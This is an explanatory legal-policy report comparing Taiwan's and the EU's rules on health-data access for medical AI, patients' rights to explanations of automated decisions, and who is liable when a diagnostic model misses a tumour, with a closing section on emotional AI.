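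The access body would then check the purpose. The regulation counts training and testing algorithms, including medical AI, as scientific research if the work contributes to public health or better care and aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. For the EHDS, this answers the question that Meszaros and Ho posed, and companies and universities can both apply under the heading of scientific research. The regulation bans using the data to advertise, to develop harmful products such as tobacco, or to make decisions that harm people, such as denying them insurance or a job.

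If the access body grants a permit, the company gets anonymised data unless it has shown that this would not be enough. It then gets pseudonymised scans without the key that links them to patients. Its staff work on the scans inside a secure system and may take out only non-personal data. Trained models are a difficult case here, as in Taiwan, because they may not count as anonymous. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing the work, and the access body publishes information about applications and permits.

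Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out does not affect permits already granted. Member states may pass laws that override opt-outs for certain important public purposes. Only public bodies or others entrusted with public tasks can use such an override, so an ordinary company could not use it for its tumour model.

These rules cover several of Ho's conditions for partnerships. The applicant must justify the project, the public can see who uses the data, and an outside authority makes the decision, which is a stronger check than a joint body run by the partners. But the regulation does not stop hospitals and companies from making private agreements outside the permit system. A deal like the one at the Royal Free could therefore still begin with a contract, with only the GDPR governing the data.

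### Taiwan and the EU compared

Ho first compares how the Taiwanese and EU systems came about. Taiwan acted because its Constitutional Court found gaps in the law, while the EU's institutions negotiated a common scheme. Taiwan has one legal system and one national insurer, so Ho expects it to fit its rules to local conditions more easily than the EU, which has to connect countries with different health systems, technology and attitudes to data.

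A World Health Organization survey supports Ho's concern about uneven progress. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 of the 50 responding states had an authority that controls access to health data. Only 12 of the 27 EU members had adopted a governance framework for such data. Five of the 33 states with health data hubs stored genomic data in them. Governments reported these figures themselves between June 2024 and March 2025, and some will have made progress since then.

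Ho also finds that Taiwan and the EU both want to give people more control over their data, clarify the law on secondary use, especially where companies are involved, and create bodies to review access. Ho suggests that these shared features could form a basis for global standards. The final laws make that harder because they treat companies differently, and each includes a part of Ho's programme that the other omits. Taiwan bars applications made for commercial profit but requires a payment to the insurance fund if research later brings industrial benefits. The EU lets companies apply and charges fees for access, but does not require them to share their profits.

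Taiwan and the EHDS also differ on sending data abroad. Ho has written a separate chapter on moving genomic data across borders, and the 2025 slides reproduce a rule that shows Taiwan can be strict. Under its Human Subjects Research Act, a researcher needs the participant's written consent, a guarantee from the foreign institution, and approval from both an ethics board and the government to send still-linkable material to a foreign study. The EHDS instead links national access bodies so that researchers in one member state can use data from another. A global standard would have to reconcile these approaches, and trust in the receiving country's supervision would matter at least as much as the wording of the rules.

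Ho warns that added bureaucracy could slow access to data and threaten innovation, but gives no figures. The EHDS deadlines give a rough idea of the possible delay. An access body ordinarily has three months to decide on a complete application, hospitals then have up to three months to supply the data, and the body has two more to make it available. A company could wait eight months even if everyone meets these deadlines, and the regulation allows extensions. That is a long time in AI development, but negotiating separately with dozens of hospitals in several countries could easily take longer. Delay is likely to hurt small companies and university teams most, since they have less money to keep going while they wait.

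## Who must explain a medical AI's output, and who is liable when it is wrong?

Data rules govern whether a company may build a model, but not who is responsible to the patient when the model's output misleads a doctor. Hu (2026), in *從國際趨勢探討智慧醫療之監理原則*, attributes the difficulty to medical law's assumptions that a human professional makes the judgement and that someone can clearly be held responsible for it. Medical AI makes both assumptions harder to maintain, because the doctor signs the report while the company that built the software knows far more about why it fails.

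### Ho on generative AI in medicine

Ho's December 2024 article is about AI that produces new images, text or molecules, not AI that only classifies or predicts. Ho describes uses such as enhancing medical images, helping with diagnosis, tailoring treatment and designing drugs. The introduction names two older techniques, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, which learn the patterns in existing data and create new examples. Hospitals are now also bringing in language models that draft medical records and answer patients.

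Ho lists several problems: privacy, whether the output is true, whether anyone can explain it, who is responsible for it, and whether existing rules can keep up. Ho also points out that medical AI models can generate results that do not exist in reality. For example, software that sharpens a blurred scan might smooth away a small tumour, and a doctor who sees only the sharpened version would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The free preview ends before Ho's recommendations.

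Ho also warns that bias could lead to wrong diagnoses or an unfair distribution of care. Wu Chun-ying, a professor of biomedical informatics, explained how in a lecture written up by 王 (2025). A hospital's records may contain more men than women, or lack results for tests that some patients never had. A badly chosen algorithm can amplify the imbalance, and generating artificial data to fill the gaps may make it worse.

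A model's average accuracy can hide poor results for one group of patients. Suppose 900 men and 100 women each have one tumour, and a model finds 95% of the men's tumours but only 70% of the women's. It has found 925 of 1,000 tumours, so its maker can truthfully advertise a rate of 92.5%. Accuracy may also vary with patients' origin. Chan, Kosik and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the Editor*, warn that models developed on Western patients may be less reliable for Asian ones, and that models trained mainly on Taiwanese data may not work as well elsewhere.

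### Does a patient have a right to an explanation?

Ho's 2020–2021 research project was about the GDPR's disputed "right to explanation" and what it means for due process, the principle that people should be able to understand and challenge decisions about them. The dispute comes from the GDPR's wording. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. But only a non-binding recital mentions an explanation of the particular decision.

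The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes most medical care. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of an AI that assesses whether a COVID-19 patient may leave hospital. Article 22 would apply if the AI decided alone, but not if it only advised a doctor who made the final decision. The doctor's involvement must be meaningful, though, which means the doctor must have the authority and competence to change the result and must do more than routinely approve it. How much more the doctor must do is still debated. A radiologist who reads each scan clearly does enough, but one who signs off hundreds of low scores without opening the images may not.

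Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have strengthened the patient's position. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The case was about lending, but by analogy, a cancer risk score that doctors almost always follow might also count as one.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the procedure had actually used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a copy of the algorithm would not, since she could not be expected to understand it. If the company claims the information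 is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

The ruling partly supports a proposal by the law professor Huang (2023) in *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*. Huang argued that people need to know how the system treated others like them, what data trained it, which factors matter most and how well it performs, but not its source code or the exact weight of each factor. The court agreed that technical detail is not what matters, but it asked for an explanation more specific to the person than a general description of the model.

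The court said that one purpose of an explanation is to let people contest the decision. Bayamlioglu (2021), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, had already argued that the right to contest is a due process rule that requires some transparency. Ho's project title also moves from explanation to due process, and Academia Sinica's staff page lists procedural safeguards alongside explainability among Ho's interests, but neither states what procedure Ho would require. The procedure matters because the 2025 ruling kept the GDPR's limit to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A patient whose doctor genuinely reviewed the scan can still request a copy of the personal data, including any score, but probably cannot use the ruling to demand an explanation of the score.

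### When a model misses a tumour

Suppose the patient whom a doctor sent home because of a low score learns 18 months later that a tumour was visible on the scan. This case is invented, and the legal analysis of it that follows is not Ho's.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove in Taiwan | What the patient must prove in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Harm, its cause, and carelessness beyond reasonable clinical discretion | National law decides, but usually fault, harm and causation |
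| Hospital | The doctor's fault, or the hospital's own fault in managing the software | National law decides, but usually fault, harm and causation |
| Manufacturer | Harm caused by the product, after which the maker must show that it was reasonably safe | A defect, harm and causation, with some help from the court |

Causation is a problem in all of these claims. If the cancer had already spread when the doctor took the scan, finding it then might not have changed the outcome.

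Under Taiwan's Medical Care Act, courts judge a doctor by the medical standards, equipment and working conditions of the time and place. Hu and Weng (2026), in *人工智慧遠距醫療實務應用下之法制問題探討*, stress that this means judging a decision by what the doctor could reasonably have known, not by its outcome. (Weng is Weng Shao-jen, an engineering professor, not the legal scholar Weng Yi-hung.) In their most relevant example, an AI fails to predict a dangerous drop in blood pressure during dialysis. The staff are probably not negligent if they kept checking the patient as usual, but they may be if they relied on the AI alone.

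On that reasoning, the doctor who missed the tumour would probably lose if any competent radiologist would have seen it. If it was barely visible and the doctor examined the scan properly, the patient's case would be much weaker.

Hu and Weng also discuss the reverse case, in which the AI flags a possible lung cancer and the doctor chooses only to monitor it. The doctor is not negligent just because the AI turns out to be right. But a court may treat a clear alert as a warning that the doctor should have addressed, so Hu and Weng advise doctors to record their reasons for disagreeing. Since doctors can face liability for ignoring a correct score as well as for trusting a wrong one, ordering another test may look like the safest legal choice even when it does little for the patient.

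Taiwan's radiologists may also not have time to check everything again. According to Chan and colleagues, Taiwan has 5.8 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with about 13 in the EU, and more than 140 of its hospitals use AI to read low-dose chest CT scans. Heavy workloads make doctors more likely to accept the software's answer without looking closely enough.

A hospital in Taiwan can be liable as the doctor's employer. Hu and Weng argue that it may also be at fault for choosing unsuitable software, failing to test it locally, or training its staff badly. These failings could matter more than one doctor's mistake because they affect every patient whose scan goes through the system. But a criminal trial of one doctor is a poor way to judge whether the hospital should have bought the software, and in Wu's account, Taiwanese medical disputes are still mostly criminal cases, and individual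 doctors face a much higher risk of being sued than hospitals do.

Under Article 7 of Taiwan's Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer that proves it was not negligent is still liable, though the court may reduce the damages. This is stricter than Wu's account, which says that the manufacturer may have to prove it was not at fault. The manufacturer's better defence is that the product was as safe as people could reasonably expect at the time.

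The patient may first have to show that the software counts as a product. *從負責任AI執行論醫療AI開發及應用* (吳, 2026) explains that Taiwan's Medical Devices Act expressly covers diagnostic software. But that law regulates safety and does not determine who pays compensation. The rules under the Consumer Protection Act define goods as movable or immovable property, which fits a scanner better than a program that runs in the cloud. A January 2026 article in Taiwan's national bar journal treats whether a diagnostic algorithm is a product or a service as still open.

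The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses the question of liability by defining software, including AI, as a product. It also abolishes the caps on damages that member states could previously set. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so older versions of the software will remain under the old rules.

A missed tumour does not by itself prove that the software is defective. If the maker said the model finds 92.5% of tumours, the model will miss some even when it works as described. The patient would have a stronger case if she could show that the model found only 70% of tumours in women and that the maker had not disclosed this. Before the directive, she might have had no way of getting those figures. Now, if she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume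 a defect, although the maker can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

The doctor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. A hospital could also face claims as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the software, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data.

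The directive does not cover claims against a doctor for carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients in the EU therefore get more help in suing the maker than in suing the hospital that chose the software.

### What the software must do before it reaches a patient

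Two EU laws apply to the tumour model before anyone is harmed. Under the Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an independent body's approval. The AI Act treats software that needs this approval as high-risk, so its maker must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep logs, describe the system's accuracy and limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically mentions the danger that users will trust the output too much. One independent body can check compliance with both laws.

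The device rules already apply, but in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would not apply directly.

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a right to an explanation, but it covers only high-risk systems on a separate list. The list includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A patient whom software places too low in an emergency queue could therefore have a right to an explanation, while a patient whose tumour was missed by a diagnostic device would not. The documents the Act requires for diagnostic software go mainly to the hospital and the regulators.

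Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is much less specific. *「人工智慧基本法」簡介* (周, 2026) summarises its seven principles, which include transparency, fairness and accountability. The Act requires the government to clarify who is liable for high-risk AI and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. It gives the government two years to revise other laws and leaves the details to individual ministries. For now, a court would have to decide the tumour case under the older laws.

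The Ministry of Health and Welfare has begun with generative AI, issuing non-binding guidelines for hospitals and clinics in May 2026 that address several of the problems Ho named. Under the guidelines, hospitals should check systems for bias, tell patients how they use AI, and agree with suppliers on who is responsible for safety and maintenance. Clinicians keep final responsibility. The guidelines exclude AI agents that act on their own and leave medical devices to the existing device rules.

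A contract can settle whether the supplier reimburses the hospital, but a patient who never signed it keeps their rights. The guidelines also warn that clinicians may rely on AI so much that their own judgement deteriorates. Those clinicians can serve as the final safeguard only if hospitals give them enough time and training to disagree with the software.

### Accuracy or explanations?

Requiring explanations may protect patients less than requiring good test results. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Image software often explains a score by highlighting the area that most influenced it, which is little use when the software has missed the tumour altogether. If a less explainable model finds more cancers, insisting on the explainable one could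 lead to more deaths.

Hu and Weng reply that doctors need some explanation to exercise their own judgement, and courts need one to review what happened. They want companies to disclose the main features behind a result, how confident the system was, and where it should or should not be used, but not every technical detail. Test results cannot replace this information, because they show how often a model errs but not whether a doctor should have noticed a particular error.

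Both sides are partly right, and the law can accommodate both. Regulators can require accuracy tests, with separate results for groups such as women and older patients, before a hospital uses the software. Courts mostly need records of the score, the model version, its known limits and what the doctor saw. A developer can supply these records even when nobody can explain how the model works, so withholding them is harder to justify than using the model.

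### Trustworthy emotional AI

Ho's current project is about making "emotional AI" trustworthy. Its title, the only published description, indicates that it will develop a conceptual framework, ethical norms and a governance structure. Ho's other statements suggest what "trustworthy" might mean. The abstract of the data governance talk links a trustworthy AI ecosystem to both innovation and accountability, and Ho's AI Governance Laboratory connects trustworthy AI with a "human-centric approach". These aims are still too broad for a hospital to act on. Ho also spoke about a related subject in *Privacy and Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

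Emotional AI strengthens the case for explanations. No test can confirm that someone is anxious or sad in the way a biopsy can confirm a tumour. If software judges from a patient's face and voice that she is exaggerating her pain, its accuracy is hard to measure, and she is often the person best placed to say it is wrong. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It lists other emotion recognition systems among those covered by Article 86, so the patient could have a right to an explanation if a hospital used the result to make a serious decision about her care.
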